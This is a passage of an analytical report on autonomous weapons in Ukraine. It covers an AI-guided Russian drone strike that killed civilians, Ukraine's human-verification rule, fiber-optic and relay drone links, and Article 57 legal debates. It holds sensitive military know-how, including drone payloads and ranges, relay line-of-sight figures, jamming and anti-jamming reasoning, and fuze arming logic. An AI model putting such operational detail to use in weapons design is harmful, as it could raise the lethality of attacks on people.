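The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia mass-produces. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing AI-guided versions over the city since May, and investigators had found similar wreckage before the fatal attack.

From this evidence, the investigators inferred that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, which it found by comparing pictures from its camera with the stored images. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, notes that jamming satellite signals does not affect this kind of navigation, because it does not depend on them, and that Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of it in the 1980s. The investigators also inferred that, near the station,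 the drone's software would look for an object it had learned to recognize, such as a propane tank, and steer toward it.

On its way to the station, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

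### What the wreckage can prove

The missing antenna and the radio silence show that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but they do not prove that it chose its own target. A drone steered through a fiber-optic cable also needs no antenna, and a cruise missile needs no radio link to reach coordinates that a person chose. The code is stronger evidence that the drone chose its own target, because a weapon that only had to reach one set of coordinates would not need to recognize propane tanks.

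Some of the evidence comes from two similar drones that failed to explode. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage, and the reporters photographed the computer in each drone. Nvidia examined the photographs and confirmed that they showed its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

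Accounts also differ on which computers the investigators could read. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators read data from this attack as well as from intact test drones. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) mentions only chips from drones that did not explode. If those were the only chips they read, investigators can only infer what the fatal drone could recognize by assuming that it carried the same software as the others. That assumption is reasonable for a series of test flights, but Russian engineers may have changed the software between flights.

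It is also unclear whether the drone had found a target before it crashed. A drone flying straight at a propane tank it can see should not hit a wall, because the wall would also hide the tank. The Molniya may have spotted the tanks over a rooftop and then lost height or turned too wide, or it may still have been following its programmed route without having found a target. In that case, the three people died in a navigation accident before the software had chosen a target. ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, a Ukrainian account of the investigation, describes the propane tanks only as the "probable" target.

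Ukraine has good reason to publicize Russian attacks on civilians, but the investigation doesn't rest on its word alone. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. She had been cautious about such claims before, denying in an earlier interview with Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that anyone was using "killer robots" in Ukraine yet.

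The evidence is therefore strong that Russia is flying drones built to pick their own point of impact, but weaker that this drone had picked one before it hit the wall.

Because the computer was unencrypted, anyone who recovered an intact drone could also read its route and target class. Encryption would have prevented this, but it would also have kept the information from the people investigating why three civilians died.

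### Ukraine's rule and its own tests

UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that Ukraine's Ministry of Defense prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. Yet the same article describes Ukraine as having no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Perhaps the ministry's rule is an internal order for certain systems rather than a general policy.

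Accounts of the rule's content also differ. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception, but Ukraine openly uses AI in that stage. In June 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defense minister, announced a successful combat trial of a drone that intercepts Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. According to InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026), an operator selects the target on a screen and clicks once, and the interceptor then flies out, recognizes the Shahed and steers into it by itself. Fedorov said the technology automated 95% of the process. In practice, the rule seems to be that a person must choose the target and software may do the rest.

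Human confirmation can also be a formality. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. But even a hurried operator might notice that the system has mistaken a passenger plane for a Shahed drone.

Fedorov himself described tests that are hard to reconcile with the rule. On July 31, The New York Times published an interview he gave after leaving office, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports him saying that Ukraine had used strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He said the drone was not in mass production.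 Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from these tests.

Nobody can confirm the target of a drone without a radio link during its flight. A person could confirm a class of target and an area before launch, but that is pre-delegation, and it stretches the ordinary meaning of verifying a target in the final stage. If it does not satisfy the ministry's rule, then either the ministry exempted tests or the tests broke the rule. The same question applies to the Bakhmut test, though it is unclear whether the rule already existed in 2024.

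Ukrainian practice may be moving faster than the rule elsewhere too. An opinion article, The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), claims that autonomous Hornet drones struck Russian supply routes around Mariupol in June without human intervention. This is weak evidence, because the article describes drones locking on to targets, which they can also do after an operator has chosen the target. Earlier research for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

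Some people in Ukraine want to relax the rule. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing this with defense companies. Fedorov intends to keep campaigning for robotic weapons, and while still minister he predicted in The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots* that robotic systems would one day do all the fighting. As of early December 2026, Ukraine does not appear to have changed its position, though a ministry at war could loosen an internal rule without announcing it.

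### Which limits were missing

The two attacks had nearly opposite weaknesses. The table includes some inferences from how such drones normally work.

| Bound | Near Bakhmut | In Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A chosen area at the front | One gas station, at the end of a programmed route |
| Time | Probably only the life of the battery | Probably only the length of the flight |
| Target class | Apparently any person or vehicle | Objects such as propane tanks |
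| Number of attacks | Probably one per drone, so ten at most | One per drone, with about six drones in the group |
| Conditions for stopping | None known | None known |
| Protection for people nearby | None known | None known |

The drones near Bakhmut had no limit on the class of target they could attack. The crew relied on the choice of area instead, assuming that everyone there was an enemy soldier who was still fighting. That might be true of nearly everyone close to the front. But limits on time and area alone, which the American directive also requires, would not have made the drones more selective inside the area.

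In Zaporizhzhia, the target class was narrow and the software may have been able to recognize a propane tank, but the limit on area failed. The planners had apparently picked a single gas station, but nothing prevented the warhead from exploding before it got there. The invented order has a similar gap, since its engagement box limits where the munition may attack but not where it may crash on the way.

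### What a tighter authorization would have prevented

The simplest change near Bakhmut would have been to allow attacks only on military vehicles. That would have spared the two soldiers, but the people who launched the drones did not want that. A commander who wants to attack soldiers needs a way to exclude anyone among them who may not be attacked, and software that recognizes people does not make that distinction.

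Suppose an area contains 20 people, of whom 18 are soldiers who are still fighting, one is a wounded soldier who can no longer fight, and one is a civilian. If ten drones each independently pick a person at random to attack, the chance that at least one attacks the wounded soldier or the civilian is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. These numbers are invented, but making the drones better at detecting people would not lower the chance, because every drone in the example has correctly found a person.

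A smaller area would help more. If a reconnaissance drone had just watched a trench and seen only soldiers firing from it, the crew could authorize an attack on that trench for the next five minutes. This would be close to the case of the isolated headquarters, where the decision to attack rests mostly on what the commander already knows. The authorization would still not account for a soldier who tried to surrender during those five minutes.

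The crew could also have sent the drones one or two at a time and inspected the area between attacks, though this would have been slower and given the soldiers more warning. Piloted drones evidently could fly there afterward, so jamming did not always block the link. If the purpose had been only to kill the soldiers, piloted drones might have done it with an operator watching. One academic who commented on the test for New Scientist concluded that it showed the military value of keeping humans involved.

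A fuze that armed only near the gas station might have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia. Suppose the propane tanks stood 60 meters beyond the apartment building and the fuze armed within 30 meters of them. With a position error of up to 20 meters, the drone would have calculated that it was at least 40 meters from the tanks when it hit the wall, and the warhead would have stayed safe. With an error of 40 meters, it might have calculated 20 meters and armed too soon. The distance from the edge of the arming zone to the nearest home therefore has to be larger than the worst navigation error, and a crowded city may not have enough room.

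Even with such a fuze, a Molniya that fell on a crowd without exploding could kill someone, and it would leave a live warhead in the street. Tu.no attributes the three deaths to debris from the drone, while the other accounts describe an explosion.

Planners could also have chosen a route that avoided the apartment building, or had the drone turn away and come down in an empty place if it lost sight of a clear path. Either change would have made the drone more likely to reach the station and hit the propane tanks. The tanks can burn or explode among customers and staff, so the drone might have killed more people if it had hit its target.

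Most of the danger to civilians in Zaporizhzhia came from the decision, made before launch, to send a group of armed drones to a gas station in a city. Whether the station was a lawful target is a separate question, but a stricter target profile or a more accurate map would not have corrected that decision. A pilot with a working radio link might have steered around the building, or called off the attack on seeing the people below. But the pilot might also have flown into the tanks, since hitting them was apparently the mission.

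## Fiber-optic cables and relay drones as ways to keep the operator connected

Both armies in Ukraine have found ways to keep operators connected to drones despite jamming. They steer many of their short-range drones through fiber-optic cables, and Russia relays radio signals from one aircraft to the next so that pilots can guide attacks far behind the front. With a working link, a person can still choose the target minutes or seconds before the strike. These links weaken the usual argument for weapons that choose their own targets, which is that jamming leaves an army no alternative because a weapon that waits for an operator fails as soon as it loses the signal. How much they weaken it depends on how far the links reach and what they cost.

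### A drone at the end of a cable

A fiber-optic drone carries a spool of bare glass fiber, about as wide as a human hair, which unwinds behind it in flight. A converter on board turns the camera's picture into light and sends it down the fiber, and the operator's commands travel back along the same fiber. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), the spool and converter replace the antennas and radio modules of an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera.

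Jammers don't affect the light inside a fiber-optic cable. A drone controlled through one also doesn't emit a radio signal, so the detectors that normally warn soldiers of approaching drones don't pick it up. Hills don't block the link, and a Ukrainian team commander quoted by The Kyiv Independent likes using these drones to look inside sheds and hangars. Soldiers can still see, hear and shoot at the drone.

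The main disadvantage is weight. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, and without it the drone could carry that much more explosive or battery. Euromaidan Press' *No radio signal, no way to jam it* gives figures for the top three models in a Ukrainian ranking from July 2026:

| Drone | Payload | Top speed | Flight time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beshket | Up to 4 kg | 90 km/h | Up to 16 minutes | $2,170 |
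| Deadliner Q1 | 2 kg | 110 km/h | At least 20 minutes | $1,810 |
| Vyriy Opto 10 | 1 kg | 80 km/h | 21 minutes | About $2,000 with a thermal camera |

Most Ukrainian units fly fiber-optic drones 15 to 25 kilometers, and a few are learning to work at 40 or 50. Pilots keep some fiber in reserve for turns, so a 20-kilometer spool allows missions of only 16 to 18 kilometers, according to Taifun's *Fiber-Optic Drones*.

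Safronov (2026) reported in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese company now sells spools of up to 100 kilometers of optical fiber in Russia. Few small quadcopters could use one. The Vyriy cruises at 60 kilometers per hour, and its battery lasts about 21 kilometers, almost exactly the length of its cable. At that speed, a 100-kilometer flight would take an hour and 40 minutes and would probably require a winged aircraft.

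### How cables break and what they reveal

Long flights regularly snap the fiber, and the crew then loses the drone, sometimes with a heavy warhead still attached. DroneXL (2026) reported that a Ukrainian platoon had tested a drone with a backup radio, which adds only about $60 to the price. A jammer could still block the radio, but the crew would have a chance to steer an armed drone after the cable broke.

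Many failures begin before takeoff. The fiber has no protective sheath, and a kink or uneven winding can ruin a whole spool. Soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda about a vehicle that made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Pilots also tear cables by flying badly. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* cites military bloggers who say defenders have tried to cut the cables with a 150-meter fence of spinning barbed wire.

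The cable can also reveal the crew's position. DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) notes that it can become visible, and an intact cable leads back to the operator. Following one for 15 kilometers through fields full of old cable would be slow and dangerous, but if a crew launches repeatedly from one place, the cables converge there, and an enemy drone that spotted them shining in the sun would only have to follow the last stretch.

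### The spread from Kursk

Russia began using fiber-optic FPV drones in the spring of 2024, and Ukraine soon followed. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that the drones first appeared in large numbers that August, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. In the spring of 2025, an elite Russian drone unit called Rubicon used them to damage or destroy hundreds of vehicles there within a few weeks, and the Ukrainians, short of supplies, retreated.

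Estimates of how common fiber-optic drones are vary widely. In May 2025, they made up less than 5% of the drones in one battalion of Ukraine's Azov brigade, its commander said in *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025). In January 2026, a Ukrainian military analyst put their share at no more than 15% of all drones along the whole front. By August, an analyst who goes by Tatarigami estimated that 60% of Russian FPVs in certain key sectors used fiber, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. By September, the share in Ukraine's National Guard had reached 70%, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

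These figures cover different units and kinds of drone, so they do not show a single growth trend. They also count drones used rather than successful strikes. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Fedorov, the former defense minister, attributes more than 95% of battlefield strikes to drones, but there is no good public figure for how many of those drones were controlled by fiber-optic cable.

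Ukraine's supply of fiber-optic drones appears to be growing rapidly. Its Defense Ministry said its forces received 374,000 of them in 2025 through central contracts. By April 2026 they had received at least another 344,000, more than 92% of the 2025 total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*.

A Russian manufacturer claims that Russia makes more than 50,000 fiber-optic drones a month, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says*. Trade data makes this plausible. China shipped about 528,000 kilometers of optical fiber to Russia in August 2025, enough for 50,000 spools of about 10.5 kilometers each if drone makers got all of it.

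The best comparison of success rates comes from the Azov commander, call sign Yas, who estimated that about 50% of fiber-optic drones reach their targets, while the rate for radio drones can fall to 30%. At those rates, reaching ten targets takes about 20 fiber-optic drones or 33 radio drones. A radio drone would have to cost less than $1,200 to be cheaper per target reached than a $2,000 fiber-optic drone.

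This is one commander's estimate from May 2025, and it covers only fully working drones. If a fifth of the fiber-optic drones were defective, their success rate would fall to 40%.

### What a relay gains from height

A relay drone receives a radio signal and sends it on. Its main advantage is height. The table applies the formula for radio line of sight to an attack drone flying at 25 meters and a ground antenna 10 meters high:

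| Height of the relay | Ground antenna to relay | Relay to attack drone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relay | – | – | 34 km |
| 100 m | 54 km | 62 km | 116 km |
| 1,000 m | 143 km | 151 km | 294 km |

Ten times the height gives only about two and a half times the distance, and these figures are upper limits.

A relay drone can also help over short distances. Yas described landing one on a building's roof before flying a second drone inside, and said the picture was then "just perfect".

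In September 2026 Russia released video of a piloted drone hitting a business center in Kyiv, despite electronic warfare systems throughout the city. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, a second drone circled nearly 3 kilometers above and relayed the signal (Moroziuk, *'Very difficult to defeat'*, 2026). From that height it could theoretically have reached a ground antenna about 239 kilometers away.

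The relay's closeness to the attacking drone probably mattered as much. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 3 kilometers away delivers about 1,100 times as strong a signal as an identical one 100 kilometers away, and a jammer needs that much more power to drown it out.

### Mesh networks and satellites, and how to break them

In a mesh network, each radio can pass messages to several others, so the signal can take another route if one relay is lost. The Ukrainian research group KI Insights estimates that these networks let Russian operators control attack drones and receive their video from about 150 to 175 kilometers away, roughly twice as far as a year earlier, according to dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km*. In July, a Russian unit piloted a drone into a gas plant about 125 kilometers from Russian-held territory.

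Spare relays make the connection much more likely to survive. Suppose a signal has to pass through four relays in a row, and defenders have a 20% chance of shooting down each one. The chain survives only 41% of the time. With three relays at each stage, any one of which is enough, a working path survives about 97% of the time.

Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) includes a claim that Russian networks keep working even after losing 80% of their drones. In this example, losses that high would leave a working path only 6% of the time with three relays per stage, and about 63% of the time with ten. The claim could be true of a dense swarm, but not of a thin chain reaching toward a distant target.

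Each relay also adds delay to the video, which makes fast-moving targets harder to hit. But Ukraine's air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, told RBC-Ukraine that Russian operators already use such networks to strike moving targets. The delay probably matters much more when the target is a speeding car than when it is a train.

Jamming a whole mesh is hard because it has so many radios. Its ground stations are easier to attack, since they have to be near the border or the front. Ukraine dismantled a Russian relay network in Belarus, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia built an invisible web of Shahed relay towers in Belarus*. In October 2026, Moroziuk still listed the Belarusian border among the starting points for Russian relay chains, so Russia may have rebuilt part of the network.

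Directional antennas concentrate on a narrow beam, so a jammer off to one side has much less effect. But they have to stay pointed at each other as the aircraft move. They also do little against a jammer inside the beam, such as one near the target when a relay behind the attacking drone is trying to receive the drone's video.

A satellite link removes the need for a chain of relays. In late 2025 a cheap Russian Molniya drone flew more than 230 kilometers under live control through Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secretive Rubikon unit set new Molniya drone range record* (2025). In early February 2026 SpaceX blocked the unauthorized terminals that Russian forces were using, and Russia had to switch to mesh radios. Ukraine also depends on Starlink, and outages have repeatedly disrupted its drone units, according to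 IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios*.

Sources disagree on whether Russia can jam Starlink. Roy Gardiner, an analyst who supports Ukraine's defense industry, told 404 Media that jamming it is impractical. *Командир РФ Варяг рассказал о дронах ВСУ "Баба-яга" на оптоволокне* (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, repeats a war correspondent's claim that new devices can jam it, each protecting about 20 square kilometers. Both could be partly right, because a jammer that protects a stretch of road can't cover a whole front. Covering the engagement box in the invented order would take 30 of these devices.

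### Following a target or choosing one

Defenders often put jammers on vehicles and in trenches, so a radio drone may have a good link for most of its flight and lose it just before impact. Terminal guidance software covers this gap by tracking a vehicle that the operator has marked on the screen and steering the drone into it. A drone flying at 90 kilometers per hour that loses its link 500 meters from the target reaches it in 20 seconds, so the operator's information is 20 seconds old at impact. In the invented order, it could be several hours old.

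In American terms this is a semi-autonomous weapon, much closer to a homing missile than to the drones near Bakhmut.

The same hardware can often either follow a target a pilot has picked or choose one itself. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described a drone called Bumblebee that can recognize a target from a database, lock on to it and guide itself to impact, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). If a pilot picks a truck, the software only follows it, but if the drone flies without a pilot and attacks the first truck that matches the database, the software has chosen the target.

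The difference can also disappear during an attack. Suppose a truck drives behind some trees for five seconds. At 60 kilometers per hour it travels 83 meters in that time, and another truck may come out on the far side. Software that accepts any matching truck has replaced the operator's choice with a target class. Designers could make the drone break off the attack unless it can confirm that it is following the same truck. Testers could check this by hiding two identical trucks behind a screen and counting how often the drone switches between them.

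### Which missions can keep an operator

The short range of a cable matters little for much of the fighting in Ukraine. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, describes a Ukrainian plan for a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometers deep in which drones would stop all enemy activity. A 20-kilometer spool covers that distance if the crew launches from close to the front. Other missions are harder:

| Mission | Possible link | Main difficulty |
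|---|---|---|
| Attacking troops and vehicles within about 20 km | Cable | Broken fiber and high prices |
| Watching a nearby road for hours or days | Cable, with the drone on the ground | An operator has to stay on duty |
| Striking fixed targets up to about 175 km away | Mesh network | Enough relays have to survive |
| Striking targets hundreds of kilometers farther away | Satellite | Access, outages and jamming |
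| Attacking ships on the open sea | Satellite or several relay aircraft | No ground stations along the way |
| Waiting for a radar deep in enemy territory | Satellite or relays | The link has to last for the whole wait |

A cable makes long waits possible near the front. The Beshket flies for only 16 minutes, but in ambush mode it can wait up to 48 hours for a target, presumably sitting on the ground. In some ways it is like a mine with an operator, who can leave it where it is after learning of a ceasefire or seeing a bus on the road.

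At sea, the distances are much greater. The old anti-ship Tomahawk had to reach targets up to 250 nautical miles (463 kilometers) away. If the ship's antenna were 30 meters high and the missile flew at 25 meters, one relay at an altitude of 1,000 meters would extend contact to about 304 kilometers. Two relays could cover the full distance, but each would have to stay in position far from land, and an enemy fleet could shoot it down.

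A munition that circles for hours, like the Harpy, is the hardest to keep connected. If the hypothetical munition operated 120 kilometers from its commander, a relay halfway between them at 1,000 meters would be high enough to keep them in contact. But the relay would have to stay up for the whole search, perhaps within reach of the air defenses that the munition was sent to destroy. A crew that turned on its radar to shoot down the relay would reveal itself to the munition, so a commander could accept losing some cheap relays. But losing the relay would also cut off the operator just when the munition had found a target.

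### Cost, pilots and what remains of the argument

The price of fiber is now one of the better arguments for autonomy even at short range. Vesti's *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that fiber rose from about $4 to $30 per kilometer between the spring and November of 2026. At $30, the fiber for a 20-kilometer spool costs $600, which may be more than the cost of a small onboard computer that can recognize targets. Demand from data centers may keep the price high. Gardiner expects the shortage to speed up work on at least partly autonomous drones.

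Radio links can be expensive too. KI Insights estimates that an ordinary Molniya costs about $800 to $1,200 and one with mesh equipment about $4,000 to $5,000. That may help explain why the Molniyas Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no link, even though it had begun fitting others with mesh radios early that year.

But the same small computer can follow a target that a pilot has selected over an ordinary radio, which is cheaper than using a long cable and still leaves the choice to a person. The radio has to work until the drone is close enough to see the target, so this method fails when jamming covers the whole approach. A cable is most worth its price in those conditions.

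The shortage of pilots leads to a similar conclusion. According to ISW, an American institute that tracks the war, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv observed that Russian forces there still relied mostly on radio drones because they lacked trained operators. Yas also warned that unskilled pilots lose many fiber-optic drones. Software that flies the route and steers the final approach would reduce the skill pilots need.

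Software can also let each operator handle more drones. The Ukrainian company 3DTech makes a system called Hydra that controls up to five fiber-optic drones from one console, and is testing it with remote operators connected through Starlink (RBC-Ukraine's *Людей мало, компоненти імпортні* (2026)). If choosing a target takes one minute of a 20-minute flight, one operator has time to choose for all five drones, unless they all find something at once. The case for autonomy is stronger when dozens of drones arrive together, because people may not have time to look at every target.

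Having an operator does not ensure that an attack is lawful or careful. For example, someone watched live video from the drone that hit the business center in Kyiv.

Jamming therefore justifies little advance authorization near a static front, where an army can use fiber-optic cables and terminal guidance. The case for advance authorization is stronger at sea and deep in enemy territory, especially when the target may not appear for hours. Even there, a commander who cannot receive video may still be able to send an order to stop.

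Such an order needs very little data. Suppose video takes 2 million bits per second, and a coded stop message takes 100 bits spread over ten seconds. At the same power, the transmitter can put 200,000 times as much energy into each bit of the message as into each bit of video. Suppose also that video just gets through when the transmitter and an equally powerful jammer are both 120 kilometers from the munition. Moving the jammer to 1 kilometer away makes its signal at the munition 14,400 times stronger, which blocks the video but not the message.

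A stronger jammer could still block the message, and the signal would need a clear path, perhaps through a relay. But with such a receiver, the hypothetical commander would have a good chance of stopping the munition after headquarters cancelled the bombers at 02:45.

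## The law of attack and the Geneva talks: whether advance judgment is enough

If a commander can still get a stop order through to a munition, the law may require the commander to send it. The duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions and lists the precautions an attacker must take. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but customary law, which also binds countries outside the treaty, contains similar duties. Three of them matter most for an attack that someone authorizes in advance:

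- Verify. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective and that the law does not forbid attacking it.
- Weigh. They must not launch an attack if they should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Cancel. If they learn that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must do everything feasible to call off or pause the attack.

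*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Article 57 doesn't specify how long before a strike someone may perform these duties, or how long the result remains valid. SIPRI researchers treated both as open questions in 2021.

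### Verifying a target that nobody has found yet

The commander in the invented order approves a class of objects, but the munition destroys one particular object. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, thinks the duty to verify concerns the particular object. He notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked". Deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher and not a truck.

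War crimes judges reasoned similarly in the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled Sarajevo. They would not accept the character of a zone as proof that attacks inside it were lawful, and required a case-by-case assessment. By the same logic, drawing an engagement box does not make everything inside it a lawful target.

Sari divides verification into four parts. Applied to the invented order, they look like this:

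| Part of the duty | Who performs it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff study the area, and the munition detects signals | Before and after launch |
| Assessing its reliability | Staff decide how close a match must be, and the munition compares signals | Before and after launch |
| Deciding what the law allows | The commander decides that enemy air-defense radars are military objectives | Before launch |
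| Confirming that this object is one of them | The munition | Just before it attacks |

The legal decision about the class stays valid for a long time, since an enemy air-defense radar will normally remain a military objective as long as the fighting continues. Information about particular objects goes out of date much sooner. Sari cites the British military manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves out. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting an object on an approved target list does not end the duty to keep checking it. Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying the target at launch, because no particular target exists yet.

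In Sari's view, a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy is left with a fairly modest task. It recognizes a radar by the emission that defines this class of target, and attacks immediately. Sari contrasts this with a hypothetical weapon based on the Israeli SPICE-250 guided bomb, which would search an area for several kinds of target by comparing camera images with features it has learned. Those features may be a poor substitute for the ones that matter legally. The contrast is fair, but Sari makes the Harpy's task sound a little too easy, since the munition could still attack a captured radar in friendly hands.

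Countries also disagree about how certain an attacker has to be. Under the British manual, a possible target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires the target to be more likely lawful than not, and France requires reasonable certainty.

In the earlier example of a box with 2 air-defense radars and 20 civilian ones, whether the attack passes the Norwegian test depends on how likely the air-defense radars are to transmit. If all 22 radars transmit, about 90% of the munition's matches are correct, and the attack passes easily. If each air-defense radar has only a 10% chance of transmitting, slightly fewer than half of the matches are correct, and the attack fails. A commander who wants to meet the test therefore needs an estimate of how often enemy crews transmit that stays accurate until 04:00.

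### Weighing civilian harm at an unknown location

The expected harm to civilians depends on where the radar is, which the commander does not know. The ICRC says the commander must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

The ICRC's rule is much stricter than a test based on average civilian deaths. Suppose staff estimate a 90% chance that the radar will be in open country, where an attack would kill no civilians. There is a 9% chance that it will be near a farm, where one civilian would die, and a 1% chance that it will be in a village, where ten would. The average is 0.19 civilian deaths, which might seem acceptable for an air-defense radar. But if killing ten villagers would be excessive, the rule forbids the order until the commander excludes the village from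 the box or finds another way to prevent an attack there.

The military advantage can change too. At midnight, the commander could count the bombers' safe passage as part of that advantage. After headquarters cancels the bombers at 02:45, destroying the radar is less valuable, though it still protects other aircraft. Civilian harm that was proportionate at midnight could therefore be excessive at 03:40, even if the radar had not moved. The ICRC allows an attacker to consider how a strike on one radar contributes to a larger attack on an air-defense system, but this helps only while the larger attack is still going on.

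Sari goes further and argues that the rule on proportionate harm does not apply until someone or something has chosen a particular target. An attacker then has three ways to comply. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who judges whether the harm would be proportionate, the weapon can make that judgment itself, or designers can program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

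A jammed munition cannot contact a person for a decision, and Sari considers current AI too unsophisticated to weigh lives against military advantage. Breaking off the attack is the most realistic choice, although it would make the weapon much less useful. It would also require another sensor, since a radar receiver cannot detect a family in a barn. Even with a camera, the munition would often have to break off because the barn itself is a civilian object.

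Sari also cites the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso, who thinks advance weighing is adequate only for planned missions by weapons that do not loiter. The hypothetical munition may circle for two hours, so it would not meet that condition.

### Cancelling an attack on a munition's behalf

The duty to cancel an attack depends on information that arrives after the attack is authorized, so nobody can fulfil it in advance. The law requires only feasible precautions, but the ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. By that argument, losing the link does not necessarily end the commander's duty. If a weapon that lets a person intervene would work, the law may require the attacker to use it.

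On this reading, the duty to cancel affects which munitions a commander may launch. A munition that nobody can stop would be hard to justify near a static front, where crews can use fiber-optic cables or select a target before the link fails. Those alternatives may not exist deep in enemy territory, but even there a commander would have trouble explaining why the munition had no receiver for a short stop message, if one was available and likely to work.

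The ICRC wants weapons that nobody can stop to have a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism, with a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve the military purpose they were launched for. A timer can only approximate this. In the invented order, that purpose ends at 02:45, but the munition keeps searching for up to 75 more minutes. The ICRC adds that such mechanisms do not satisfy the duty by themselves, and that instructions issued before an attack "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions".

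### The case for judging in advance

Lawyers who defend advance judgment argue that the law assesses a decision by what the commander could have known when making it. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The negotiators of Article 57 also rejected a draft requiring attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives, and instead required them to do everything feasible to verify this. A commander who checked the area carefully and set sensible limits may therefore have complied, even if a family arrived beside the radar an hour later.

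The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt defended this kind of position in 2013. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), he argued that people who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for the consequences and for the assessments that the law requires before an attack.

Some later writers have reached similar conclusions. Sari quotes Marco Sassòli, who accepts that planners may be far from an attack in time and place, provided they define the parameters and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them. Tim McFarland finds no explicit rule requiring a person, rather than software, to complete each step of the targeting process.

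Sassòli's condition about information is hard to meet. A commander can write "enemy radars only" into an order, but a munition that cannot distinguish enemy radars from others lacks the information to apply it. Similarly, a munition that cannot detect civilians could not follow an instruction to avoid them.

### The case that it is not enough

Critics argue that advance judgment is not enough because the commander approves a class of targets, the munition strikes an object that no person has assessed, and nobody can call off the attack. Richard Moyes argued in 2016 that Article 57 addresses human beings, so a person must apply legal judgment to a specific objective at a specific time. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go furthest, arguing that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law of war requires discretion, which machines cannot exercise.

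The ICRC agrees that people must make the legal decisions, but does not conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. It treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. The 1996 rules on land mines similarly attach several duties to the laying of a mine. On this view, a commander can make the necessary judgments in advance, provided the limits on the weapon's use are tight enough for the commander to assess every possible strike.

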